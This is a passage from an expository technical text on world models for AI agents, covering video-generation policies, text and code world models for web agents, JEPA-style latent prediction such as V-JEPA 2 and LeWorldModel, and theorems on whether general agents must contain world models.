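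Google DeepMind says that Genie 4 currently supports around a minute of continuous interaction, but gen-ai.news' launch article, *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026), gave a maximum of roughly two minutes, twice that of Genie 3. Either is short for household work, since the human demonstrations for the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge last almost six minutes on average. An agent could practise picking up a mug in Genie 4, but not cooking a whole meal.

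Google DeepMind also acknowledges that visual details can drift and objects may not persist, especially in longer sessions, after several complicated edits, and when the user moves around the scene. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of leaving a castle and returning to find an extra tower. Such changes would be tolerable for a film-maker trying out camera angles, but not for an agent learning to fetch things. If cups often vanished when the agent turned away, it might learn to keep them in sight at all times. Google DeepMind lists other limits, including difficulty simulating interactions between several independent agents and imperfect accuracy in reproducing real places.

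### Generating a video of success

A video model can also do much of a policy's work. Given a camera image and an instruction such as "put the mug on the rack", it generates a video in which the task goes well. An inverse dynamics model, which infers actions from changes between frames, then works out how the robot would have to move to make that video come true. *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (2023) introduced this approach with a system called UniPi. It splits the trajectory distribution in the order that Zhu describes, with observations before actions:

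p(frames, actions | image, instruction) = p(frames | image, instruction) · p(actions | frames)

The robot carries out the inferred actions, and the model then generates a new video from the situation the robot has reached.

This design is attractive because it can learn from video of people doing things, which is plentiful. Such video almost never comes with a record of motor commands, but only the inverse dynamics model needs one. *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models* (2023) built its own version of UniPi for comparison and trained the video model first on Ego4D, a large collection of everyday activities filmed from the wearer's point of view, and then on robot footage.

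*Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) still uses this approach. The user specifies how an object should move, the video model generates a video of a robot moving it that way, and an inverse dynamics model turns the video into commands. Other systems use the same two kinds of model to produce training data for an ordinary policy.

The weak point is that an inverse dynamics model will infer some action from almost any video, including an impossible one. If a generated gripper jumps 30 centimetres between two frames a tenth of a second apart, the inferred speed is three metres per second, which may be far beyond what the robot can do. *EVA* (2026) uses the inverse dynamics model to extract actions from a generated video, and gives the video model a higher reward if those actions are smooth and stay within the robot's speed and acceleration limits. This helps the robot follow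 the video, but a smooth movement that misses the mug would also score well. *VeriTouch* (2026), which generates touch readings as well as images, instead screens its generated observations before extracting actions from them.

World action models generate video and actions together. According to *GlanceWAM* (2026), Cosmos Policy removes noise from the robot's actions, a future camera image and an estimate of the action's value in a single process. *Action Images* (2026) draws the robot's movements as pictures, so the video model needs no separate component to produce actions. The same model can generate actions along with video, predict the video that would follow from given actions, or label existing video with actions, depending on its input.

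Errors can still compound when a model generates video and actions together, but regular real-world observations can limit them. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), the model DreamZero predicts a short stretch of video and the matching actions. After the robot acts, the real camera images go into the model's history, so the next prediction starts from what actually happened. A model used as a practice environment can't be corrected this way, because practice produces no real camera images.

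Another advantage of generated plans is that people can watch them before the robot moves. But Wu and colleagues note that generating the video takes computation and adds a source of error. *ImageWAM* (2026) argues that full video prediction needlessly predicts details that don't affect the action, and uses the internal features of an image-editing model instead. GlanceWAM still generates a view several seconds ahead, but separately from the control loop, so the robot doesn't have to wait for it.

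### Environments made of text

Genie 4 often produces clear, legible writing only when the opening description contains the words. This makes it a poor substitute for a website or a shop's order database, where most of what matters is writing. For agents that work with software, researchers build text world models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of the field, define one as a function M that takes the current state and a possible action, and returns a text that describes the result:

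ŝₜ₊₁ = M(sₜ, aₜ)

The text may be a web page, the output of a program or a customer's reply. The survey argues for such models on the grounds that many language agents only react. A web agent may pick a link without predicting where it leads, and a coding agent may change a file without working out what else the change will break.

A designer must decide whether the model should write out the whole next state or only what changes. Writing out the whole state works well when states are short. In simple text games, trained models predict the next state correctly about 99% of the time. But a web page can run to thousands of tokens, and one click may change only a handful of them. If the agent asks to return some headphones, the useful prediction is that the order's status is now "return requested" and that a button for printing a label has appeared. Training on the change alone makes the model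 learn to predict those two facts rather than copy the menu bar.

Change descriptions are less suitable for long sequences, because the agent needs a complete page to act on at each step. DynaWeb, one of the systems in the survey, therefore predicts the change in words and then applies it to the old page to reconstruct the new one. In tests with WebDreamer, a planner for web agents, change descriptions were about as useful as full page code for choosing the next click, but of the formats compared, they lost accuracy fastest as the planner looked further ahead.

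### Prompting or training the model

The quickest way to build a text world model is to prompt an existing language model. WebDreamer prompts GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, to predict what would happen after a possible click on the current page. This needs no further training because the model has already learned from a lot of text about websites. But it can't predict what it never learned, such as a particular shop's return procedure. Li and colleagues cite tests in which language models identified the correct next state more than 75% of the time, but rarely exceeded 65% when they had to get a whole procedure right.

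Giving the model relevant documents helps it predict. One system in the survey, R-WoM, looks up tutorials before it predicts, which kept its predictions useful for up to three steps on a benchmark of computer tasks. In another approach, the agent briefly explores a new environment, and a language model summarises what happened as cause-and-effect rules, which go into every later prompt.

Developers with enough data can train a model on recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. WebWorld, for example, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1.06 million recorded sessions on real websites to predict the results of actions. It then taught the model to reason about those results, using worked reasoning equal to 0.09% of the data. Collecting such records is expensive, so other developers have a language model simulate the user, the agent and the environment.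 This costs very little, but it can only produce outcomes that model would already predict.

A prediction can match one of these records almost word for word and still be useless, which is a problem with the obvious training method of rewarding word-for-word matches. Suppose the real order record includes a delivery date ten days ago, and the predicted record is the same except that the date is missing. Without the date, the agent can't tell whether the customer qualifies for a refund.

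BehR, a training method that the survey describes, therefore checks whether the prediction would lead to the same decision. It takes a fixed policy π and the action a that the agent in the record took next, and computes

reward = −| log π(a | predicted state) − log π(a | true state) |

Suppose the fixed policy issues the refund with probability 0.9 when it reads the true record, but with probability 0.3 when a prediction leaves out the date. The reward is then −1.10. A prediction that words everything differently but keeps the date might lead to a probability of 0.88 and a reward of −0.02. Training with this reward preserved word-for-word accuracy and brought the outcomes of whole tasks closer to those in the real environment. One limitation is that a fact that doesn't affect the fixed policy's choice may still matter to a different agent.

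### Writing the environment as code

A language model can also write a program that serves as the environment, after which a computer runs the program and the language model plays no further part. The rule for refunds might look like this:

```python
def refund(order, today):
    if today - order.delivered > 30:
        return "Refused: delivered more than 30 days ago"
    order.status = "refunded"
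    return "Refund issued"
```

The program gives the same answer every time, however long the episode lasts, so random errors don't compound. A tester can read the rule, or run it on an order from 31 days ago and check that it refuses. Only a comparison with the real shop can show whether the rule is right. If it is wrong, for example because the shop allows only 14 days, the error affects every episode, but a programmer can correct it in one place.

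The survey describes several systems in which a model generates the environment. In one, a language model turns the written rules of a game into a Python program, and a conventional search algorithm uses that program to plan moves, much as chess programs do. AutoWebWorld represents a website as a fixed list of states and the actions that lead from one to another. A third system has produced more than 1,000 environments, each with its own database. Every tool call becomes a database query, so a program can check its effects.

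Code World Models, the programs that play games, are easily confused with the Code World Model, a neural network with 32 billion parameters that predicts a program's output without running it. Its developers continued its pretraining on 5 trillion tokens, including records of what programs did at each step. The network is therefore a trained world model of code, and unlike a program, it can get the same calculation right once and wrong the next time.

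The strengths of the three constructions are close to mirror images of their costs:

| Construction | Fidelity | Checkability | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting an existing model | Limited to what the model already knows, and falls over several steps | People can read each prediction, but nothing guarantees it | Little to set up, then a model call for each prediction |
| Training on recorded transitions | High where the records cover the situation, lower over long sequences | Developers can compare predictions with records kept out of training | Collecting and training on many transitions |
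| Writing code | Exact where the rules are right, but covers only what someone can specify | People can read, test and replay it | Writing and testing a program for each environment |

Li and colleagues recommend writing the environment as code when the rules are fixed, training a model to simulate it when the rules are open-ended but data is plentiful, and prompting a model when data is scarce. Language models now write environments so easily that the harder problem is making sure they work. The survey's main criticism is that each project checks its environments differently, for example with database conditions or unit tests, so there is no general standard for correctness.

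Many real tasks need an environment built in more than one way. Code works well for a shop's tools, but nobody could list in advance all the ways a customer can be confused, impatient or mistaken. Li and colleagues consider combinations of code and language models underexplored, although τ-bench has paired hand-written tools with a customer simulated by a language model since 2024.

### Looking ahead before a click

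A text world model can help an agent even if it's accurate for only a step or two. WebDreamer uses one to choose among the actions available on a web page. Suppose the agent has to return a pair of headphones, and it starts from the shop's account page. It first proposes several clicks. For each one, the world model predicts what would happen, and a language model scores how much closer the result would bring the agent to its goal. With invented predictions and scores, the step might look like this:

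| Possible click | Predicted result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Order history" | A list of past orders, each with a link for returns | 0.8 |
| "Help" | Articles about the returns policy | 0.4 |
| "Buy again" | A second pair of headphones, charged to the saved card | 0.0 |

The agent picks the click with the highest score. If V stands for the scoring, the rule is

a* = argmaxₐ V(M(s, a))

The agent then clicks on "Order history", and the real page loads. The list may have no links for returns, because the shop puts them on a separate page for each order. The prediction would then be wrong about the links, but the click would still be right. The agent discards the prediction, reads the real page and repeats the process from there. This is model predictive control applied to a website, and it keeps errors from accumulating from one real click to the next.

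To look two clicks ahead, the agent has the world model start from a page it has already predicted. This can reveal that a promising link leads to a dead end, but the second prediction depends on the first, and looking further ahead takes more computation. With three possible clicks and a look-ahead of two steps, the simplest method needs six predictions, plus the scoring, before the agent acts. R-WoM saves time by predicting a whole sequence in one call.

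Look-ahead is most valuable when some actions, such as "Buy again", can't be undone. If every click on a website were reversible, an agent could try the links and go back. But wrong predictions also do the most harm when actions are irreversible. Because the agent picks the action with the highest score, it tends to favour actions whose predicted results are better than the real ones. If the model wrongly predicts that "Help" opens a returns form, the agent wastes a click, but if it wrongly predicts that "Buy again" opens a page for returning the old pair, the agent may buy a second one.

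## The case for predicting representations instead of observations

A text world model can skip the menu bar and predict only what a click changes. It is harder to know what to skip in a camera image. When a robot reaches for a mug by a window, much of the image may show leaves moving in the wind, and no model can predict where each leaf will be a second later. A video model still has to generate the leaves. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and others argue instead for latent prediction, in which a model predicts the features of the next image. These features can record that the mug has moved without recording the leaves.

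Suppose the leaves cover 10,000 pixels and the mug covers 100, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. If the brightness of each leaf pixel varies unpredictably with a variance of 0.04, even the best possible prediction has a total squared error of about 400. Getting the mug completely wrong might add 0.25 per pixel, or 25, so a model trained to predict pixels reduces its error only slightly by getting the mug right. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument about the blades of grass in a field.

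In 2022, LeCun proposed agents built on latent prediction. *VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) describes the proposal as a blueprint that did not specify a training objective. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun has since left Meta to build world models at a startup, AMI, and considers large language models a dead end. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, beat a specialist robot policy on household tasks, which counts somewhat against that view. The argument for predicting representations instead of pixels doesn't depend on his view of language models.

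### Learning features for decisions

The simplest way to get features is to take an encoder that somebody has already trained and freeze it, which means leaving its weights unchanged. If φ is the encoder, the policy becomes

π(a | φ(o))

and only π has to learn from the robot's own data. The encoder might be an image network trained on web photographs. It might also be a language model that turns a command such as "close the cabinet door" into features, so that one policy can follow many commands. Yang and colleagues report that pretrained language models have even helped as starting points for policies in tasks without any text or images. They add that ready-made encoders suit real-world images and text better than tasks whose states and actions are peculiar to one domain.

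Developers can also train the encoder on trajectories. One objective is forward dynamics, which maximises

log T(sₜ₊₁ | φ(sₜ), aₜ) + log R(rₜ | φ(sₜ), aₜ)

Here the features of the current state, together with the action, have to be enough to predict the next state and the reward. Two states with the same consequences can then share the same features. The leaves remain a problem, because the model still has to predict the whole next state.

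Inverse dynamics turns the question round and asks which action led from one state to the next:

maximise log p(aₜ | φ(sₜ), φ(sₜ₊₁))

The robot arm's position helps to answer this and the leaves don't, so the encoder has no reason to keep them. But it may also drop things the agent needs to know about but can't control. For example, a car's change of speed is enough to show that the driver braked, so the features could leave out the colour of the traffic light.

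Both objectives need recorded actions, which most video lacks. Contrastive learning over time needs only the order of the frames. It minimises

−φ(sₜ₊ᵢ)ᵀWφ(sₜ) + log E[exp(φ(s̃)ᵀWφ(sₜ))]

where W is a learned matrix, s̃ is a state drawn at random from the data, and φᵀWφ scores how well two states match. Training raises the score for two moments from the same recording and lowers it for random pairs. Yang and colleagues cite a system that learned to play games with the help of YouTube videos in this way. One risk is that the encoder may learn to recognise the wallpaper, since that is often enough to tell that two frames come from the same recording.

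Masked prediction hides parts of a trajectory and has the network identify them:

maximise log [exp(Fₜᵀφ(sₜ)) / Σₛ exp(Fₜᵀφ(s))]

Fₜ is the network's output at the gap. It has to match the features of the missing state better than those of any other state. This method also works when some actions or rewards are missing from the data.

### Actions inferred from unlabelled video

Inverse dynamics models can supply missing action labels as well as features. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes how Video PreTraining trained an inverse model on a small amount of Minecraft play with recorded actions, then used it to label a much larger collection of internet videos. A policy trained on those labels could mine diamonds.

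Latent actions do without the recorded actions too. *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling* (2026) writes the method as a pair of equations, where I is an inverse model, F is a forward model and the states are feature vectors:

z = Q(I(sₜ, sₜ₊ₖ))

ŝₜ₊ₖ = F(sₜ, z)

The inverse model takes the earlier and later moments as input and encodes the change between them as z, the latent action. The forward model takes only the earlier moment and z, and predicts the later moment. Training both to reduce the prediction error makes z carry the information about the change that the forward model needs for its prediction.

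The inverse model could copy the whole later state into z instead of encoding only the action. To prevent this, many systems use Q to replace z with the nearest entry in a short list of codes, as *Self-Supervised Latent Action-Conditioned World Modeling for Time Series* (2026) explains. A choice among eight codes carries only three bits, which is enough to encode "moved left" but not a picture. The first version of Genie learned its actions from video with this kind of model. LAPA uses latent actions to pretrain vision-language-action models, according to *VideoWorld* (2025).

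The weakness is that the equations don't require the agent to have caused the change. *Reconstructing Is Not Acting* (2026) points out that the prediction error alone doesn't determine which parts of a change end up in z. If somebody walks past behind the robot, a code for "person walks past" may reduce the error more than a code for "gripper closes". *CLAM* (2025) cites evidence that labelling a small fraction of the actions makes latent actions more useful when such distractions are present. Latent actions reduce the need for labels but don't remove it, because a robot also needs some labelled data to translate the codes into motor commands.

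### The joint-embedding predictive architecture

The joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, is LeCun's design for a model that predicts features. It has two parts. An encoder E turns each image into a feature vector, and a predictor P estimates the next vector from the current one and the action:

L = ‖P(E(oₜ), aₜ) − E(oₜ₊₁)‖²

This objective differs from forward dynamics in its target, which is the features of the next image. The encoder can therefore lower the loss by leaving out details that are hard to predict, such as the leaves.

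The encoder can also leave out everything. If it turns every image into the same vector, the predictor can reach zero loss by always outputting that vector, a failure called collapse. A model that predicts pixels can't collapse this way, because its targets are the camera's images, which training doesn't change.

One way to prevent collapse is to freeze a pretrained encoder, so that the target features can't change. DINO-WM, for example, trains only a predictor on top of the image encoder DINOv2. But the world model then can't represent anything the encoder leaves out.

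Another way is to compute the target with a slower copy of the encoder. After each training step, the copy's weights θ̄ move slightly towards the encoder's current weights θ:

θ̄ ← mθ̄ + (1 − m)θ, with m just below 1

Training adjusts the encoder and predictor to match the copy's output, but never adjusts the copy directly to make it easier to match. This works well in practice, but *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) cautions that theorists don't fully understand why, because the procedure does not generally minimise any well-defined objective.

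Developers can also penalise collapse directly. A model called PLDM adds a penalty of max(0, 1 − standard deviation) for each feature, which is close to 1 if the feature is the same for every image. A second penalty discourages duplicate features. With further terms for behaviour over time, PLDM's loss has seven parts and six adjustable weights. Testing every combination of ten values per weight would take a million training runs.

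Maes and colleagues replace all these penalties with a single one, SIGReg. It projects the feature vectors onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the values along each direction are from a standard bell curve. If every image had the same features, the values would form a single spike, and the penalty would be large. The whole loss is

L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

where Z is a batch of feature vectors and λ, normally 0.1, is the only weight that needs tuning.

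### Planning towards a goal image

A trained JEPA can control a robot without a policy or a reward function. The user supplies a picture of the desired result, such as the mug on the rack, and a planner looks for actions that lead there:

1. The encoder turns the current camera image into features z and the goal image into features z_g.
2. The planner samples several hundred action sequences at random.
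3. The predictor works out the features each sequence would lead to, one step at a time, using each prediction as the input to the next.
4. The planner measures how far each sequence ends from z_g and keeps the best few.
5. It samples new sequences close to those and repeats steps 3 and 4, usually 10 to 30 times.
6. The robot carries out the first part of the plan, the camera takes a new picture, and the process starts again.

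In symbols, the planner looks for

a* = argmin ‖P(a₁ … a_T; z) − z_g‖

Real feature vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the goal's features are (4, 1), and the planner adds up the differences in each entry:

| Action sequence | Predicted features | Distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | (1, 0) | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Forward, right | (3, 1) | 1 + 0 = 1 |
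| Right, right | (0, 3) | 4 + 2 = 6 |

The planner keeps "forward, right" and next tries small variations on it. No image is generated at any point.

Setting a new task takes only a new goal image, a major advantage over training a policy for each task. But the method assumes that states with similar features are also few actions apart. In a maze, two points on opposite sides of a wall can look almost the same but be a long walk apart. The search can also return a mediocre plan, and it gets harder as the number of possible actions grows.

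### V-JEPA 2

Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, is the best-known test of this approach on real robots. Assran and colleagues first trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and trained the model to predict the features of the missing parts. A slowly updated copy of the encoder computed the target features.

They then froze the encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor that takes a robot's actions into account. This stage used less than 62 hours of video of a Franka robot arm from the public Droid dataset. The recordings included failures and had no rewards or task descriptions. They included the gripper's position in every frame, and the team used the change in position from one frame to the next as the action. The loss covered predictions one and two steps ahead, so the predictor was also trained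 to predict from its own output.

The team tested the model on Franka arms in two labs that do not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action model trained on over a million robot trajectories, which they fine-tuned on Droid.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
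| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

With 20 trials per task, the five-point difference in moving the box is a single trial, but most of the other gaps are too large to be luck. For the pick-and-place tasks, the robot received an image of the object in its grip and one of it near its destination, as well as the final goal, so it did not have to work out those intermediate steps itself.

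Assran and colleagues also ran the same kind of planner with Cosmos, a video generator that they had fine-tuned on Droid. Cosmos needed about 4 minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 needed about 16 seconds and considered ten times as many candidates. Picking up and placing an object took up to 18 actions, so planning would take up to 72 minutes with Cosmos and just under 5 with V-JEPA 2. In the one lab where they compared the two models, Cosmos never completed the pick-and-place task, while V-JEPA 2 succeeded in 80% of trials with the cup and 50% with the box.

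V-JEPA 2 is probably faster because Cosmos has 7 billion parameters and has to remove noise over many steps. The speed doesn't come from using fewer numbers, since V-JEPA 2 represents a frame with 16 × 16 × 1,408 features, or about 360,000 numbers, while the original image has only about 197,000 colour values. The comparison therefore shows that this feature predictor was much faster than this video generator, but it doesn't isolate the effect of predicting features.

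Even 16 seconds per action is too slow for most work. The model was also sensitive to the camera's position, and the team tried several positions by hand before choosing one. If the robot's base is out of view, the model can't easily infer which direction in the image is "forward".

### LeWorldModel

V-JEPA 2 relies on a huge encoder and a huge collection of video. LeWorldModel, which Maes and colleagues introduced in March 2026, has only 15 million parameters and learns its encoder and predictor together from recordings of a single environment. It trains in a few hours on one GPU. It represents each frame with 192 numbers and plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM.

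In simulation, LeWorldModel did better than DINO-WM at pushing a T-shaped block into place and at moving a two-jointed arm, and slightly worse at moving a cube in three dimensions. It did worst relative to its rivals on the easiest task, in which a dot moves between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that this may be because the dot's position takes only two numbers to describe, while SIGReg pushes the features to spread out in all 192 dimensions. But probes could read the dot's position from LeWorldModel's features as accurately as from PLDM's, so the problem is probably in the predictor or the planner.

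SIGReg also does little to correct extreme values. Yu, Hu and Xu (2026), in *QQWorld*, found many such values in LeWorldModel's features, although the penalty is supposed to prevent them. They proved that its pull on an outlier at distance h from the centre is roughly √π · h · e^(−h²/4). This pull peaks at about 1.5 when h = 1.4 but is only 0.017 at h = 5, so a value far from the centre tends to stay there. Their replacement penalty, which pulls harder on more distant values, raised the average success rate across four environments.

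Features can also vary a lot between images without responding much to the robot's actions, which makes it hard for a planner to tell one plan from another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-JEPA*, drop SIGReg and instead train a decoder D to work out the action from the change in features:

L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ‖D(zₜ₊₁ − zₜ) − aₜ‖²

If all images had the same features, the change would always be zero and the decoder could not recover the action. Their tests gave these success rates:

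| Task | PLDM | LeWorldModel | Delta-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 93.7% | 74.9% | 100.0% |
| Two-jointed arm | 64.3% | 79.9% | 81.3% |
| T-shaped block | 76.1% | 84.5% | 89.1% |
| Cube | 57.3% | 64.1% | 79.3% |

All four tasks take place in simple simulations with little happening in the background, so the results are weak evidence of how well these methods would work in a real kitchen.

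### H-JEPA and planning at several timescales

Planning one small step at a time works badly for distant goals, because prediction errors build up and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. LeCun (2022) proposed stacking several JEPAs, each predicting further ahead than the one below. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to train such a stack.

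Each level has its own encoder, which takes the features from the level below as input. One step at each level covers two steps of the level below. Planning starts at the highest level, which finds a rough route to the goal. Its first predicted state becomes the target for the next level down, and this continues until the lowest level chooses actual movements.

In one simulated task, a four-legged robot called an ant has to walk through a maze. The ant succeeded in 18% of attempts with a single level, which is essentially LeWorldModel, and in 73% with three levels, which also required less computation for planning. Probes showed that the higher levels kept the ant's position but lost much of the information about its legs. The legs swing back and forth too quickly to predict far ahead, and their exact pose matters little for choosing a route.

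Planning in stages accounts for only part of the improvement. The three-level H-JEPA succeeded in the maze almost twice as often as a comparison model that Zhang, Terver and colleagues built with the same stages but only one feature space. More levels did not always help. A fourth level lowered the maze score to 63%, and three levels did poorly on the T-shaped block, probably because the recordings were too short to provide much training data for long steps.

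At first, the method failed completely on the Droid recordings of real robots. Every recording shows a different scene, and the scene is much easier to predict than the arm, so the encoder learned to identify the scene and ignored the robot. SIGReg did not prevent this, because the features still varied from one recording to the next. Adding an inverse-dynamics loss fixed the problem, since knowing the scene doesn't reveal how the arm moved. With that loss, planning with two levels worked better than with one, but the team only compared the planned paths with those of human operators and did not run the plans on a robot.

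### Predictions that nobody can see

A standard JEPA predicts a single feature vector, even when the future is uncertain. If a mug at the edge of a table might fall or stay put, the model learns to predict an average of the two. Similarly, a robot policy trained on squared error averages the paths to the left and right of an obstacle and steers into it. Huang's alternative predicts a probability distribution over feature vectors, so a planner could account for the risk of a fall. However, the supporting experiment uses only a toy system.

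The main drawback of predicting features is that people can't watch the predicted result, as they can with a generated video. They can't tell from a list of 192 numbers that a robot is about to knock over a glass.

Developers can train a separate decoder to turn features back into pictures. LeWorldModel and H-JEPA both did so, but only to inspect their models. LeWorldModel's decoded predictions showed the general layout of the scene but lost details such as the angle of the gripper. Such pictures can also mislead, because the decoder fills in whatever the features leave out. For example, it might draw a glass standing upright because glasses usually do.

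## Whether a capable agent must contain a model of its environment

Designers can leave a world model out of an agent, as Gato's designers did, but the agent may still learn one while it learns to act. Researchers have long disputed whether it must. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an agent that keeps looking at its surroundings and reacting to them needs no internal copy. Self-driving vehicles of the 1980s illustrate his argument. Early ones built a three-dimensional model of the road and planned a path along it, but they failed because camera images did not yield an accurate enough model. Two later teams built vehicles that drove by finding the road in each image and steering to stay on it.

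Others reply that staying on a road is a narrow skill, and that an agent with many different goals must know what its actions lead to. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this claim in *General agents contain world models*. They accept that systems like Gato, which work without an explicit model, have largely supported Brooks's view so far, but they ask whether such systems have learned a model anyway.

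An earlier attempt at a proof, the good regulator theorem of 1970, is often summarised as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. A regulator that does the same thing in every state meets this condition, and it need not contain any information about the system.

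They define a world model more strictly, as an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), that comes within a stated distance of the true values.

### How a choice reveals a probability

The theorem is about goal-conditioned agents, which receive a goal as well as the history so far. A goal is an ordered list of subgoals, each of which is a state to reach or an action to take, and the number of subgoals is the goal's depth. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer who can. For every goal up to a maximum depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, where δ is the agent's failure rate. For example, if the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

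Suppose a refund agent can offer customers store credit, and each customer accepts with probability 0.3. A tester who can't look inside the agent wants to recover this number from its behaviour. The tester gives it an either-or goal for the next ten offers:

- take action A first, and then have at most k customers accept, or
- take action B first, and then have more than k customers accept.

The agent can't influence the customers, so its only real decision is the first action, which commits it to one of the alternatives. The tester repeats the question with different values of k:

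| k | Chance that at most k accept | Chance that more than k accept | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | B |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | B |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | A |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | A |

The best possible agent switches from B to A at k = 3, so the tester estimates the acceptance rate as 3/10, or 0.3. If half of all customers accepted, the agent would switch at k = 5. Each of the ten offers adds two subgoals, making the offer and getting the specified reply, and the first action adds one more, so the goal has a depth of 21.

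A higher failure rate makes the switching point less certain. An agent with δ = 0.1 must still switch at k = 3, because the worse alternative falls too far short of the better one at any k. With δ = 0.4, the agent may already choose A at k = 2, since 38% is just over 0.6 times 62%. The tester might then estimate 0.2.

The tester can recover the whole transition function by repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome. The tester needs only the agent's choices, and the proof only requires the agent to be competent at these either-or goals.

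### How accurate the model must be

Richens and colleagues proved that the error of the recovered estimate P̂ is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For n = 50 and δ = 0.1, the denominator is 49 × 0.9 = 44.1. If P = 0.5, the bound is √(0.5/44.1), or about 0.11, so the estimate must lie between 0.39 and 0.61. Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. With δ = 0.9, an agent may achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but the bound is the same at a depth of 442.

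The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P = 0.01, the error bound is about 0.02, so an estimate of zero is allowed. Suppose the refund tool pays out twice in 1% of calls. A goal of depth 49 has room for 24 calls, and the chance that none of them pays out twice is 0.99²⁴, or 79%. The agent should therefore bet on no double payments, but it should make the same bet if they never happen or happen in 2% of calls. An agent could meet the theorem's conditions without having learned that the fault exists. At a depth of 5,000, the bound shrinks to 0.002, a fifth of the true probability, but the agent must then be competent over thousands of subgoals.

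Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubt that real agents can be competent at such depths. They proved that if an imperfect agent chooses its actions using only the goal and the current state, then for any limit below 1 on its failure rate, there is a goal deep enough to make the agent exceed that limit. The original theorem still holds at any fixed depth where an agent meets its conditions. But we can't assume that an imperfect agent will keep meeting those conditions as depth increases, so we can't conclude that its model must become ever more accurate.

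Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. In a simulated maze with 625 positions, they identified the moves whose results could be predicted accurately from the agent's choices. When they put a key and a door at places that passed this test, the agent collected the key and reached the door by a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and paper at places that failed, it often got stuck in loops. An agent can evidently have a good model of some parts of its environment and a poor model of others. A practical drawback is that the tester must already know the true transition probabilities, or have good estimates of them, to tell which parts are which.

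### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

The bound requires a depth greater than 1 because it fails for myopic agents, whose goals concern only what happens immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues proved in a second theorem that even a perfect myopic agent's choices put no limit on the value of any single transition probability.

Such an agent only needs to know which action is best for each outcome. If two replies are equally likely to calm an angry customer, it can pick either, whether the chance is 30% or 90%. But in the store-credit example, the right choice depends on how often customers accept, because the agent has to compare what will happen over many offers.

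This is compatible with Brooks's argument. A vehicle that only has to correct its steering from one image to the next is nearly myopic, so it can do without a model of the road. The same reasoning does not apply to a vehicle that must plan a delivery round.

### Recovering a model in practice

To test the procedure, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. They then used a simpler version of the procedure to recover the transition probabilities from each agent's choices.

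With goals built from up to 50 attempts at a transition, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most. The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed within 4%. Every agent failed some goals entirely, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them, but good average performance seems to be enough for a low error, at least in a small environment.

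However, the team had built these agents with explicit world models. Each agent estimated transition probabilities from its experience and planned with the estimates, though the recovery procedure used only the agent's choices. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model known to be there, but it doesn't test whether an agent like Gato, which has no built-in model, acquires one by learning to act.

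*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why average performance can suffice. Suppose an agent must choose between two alternatives, one that succeeds 80% of the time and one that succeeds 20%. If it picks the worse one in a tenth of cases, it succeeds 74% of the time, which is 7.5% below the best possible rate. A low average failure rate therefore limits how often an agent can pick the worse alternative when the success rates differ widely, and Nayebi uses this to bound the model's average error. The result also covers agents that choose actions with some randomness, as most language models do.

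### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent never randomises and always sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. It also shows that when both assumptions do hold, the agent needs to be competent only at simpler goals for the theorem to apply. These goals offer a choice between two fixed sequences of subgoals. In the store-credit example, such a goal might be for the next two customers to accept or the next five to refuse.

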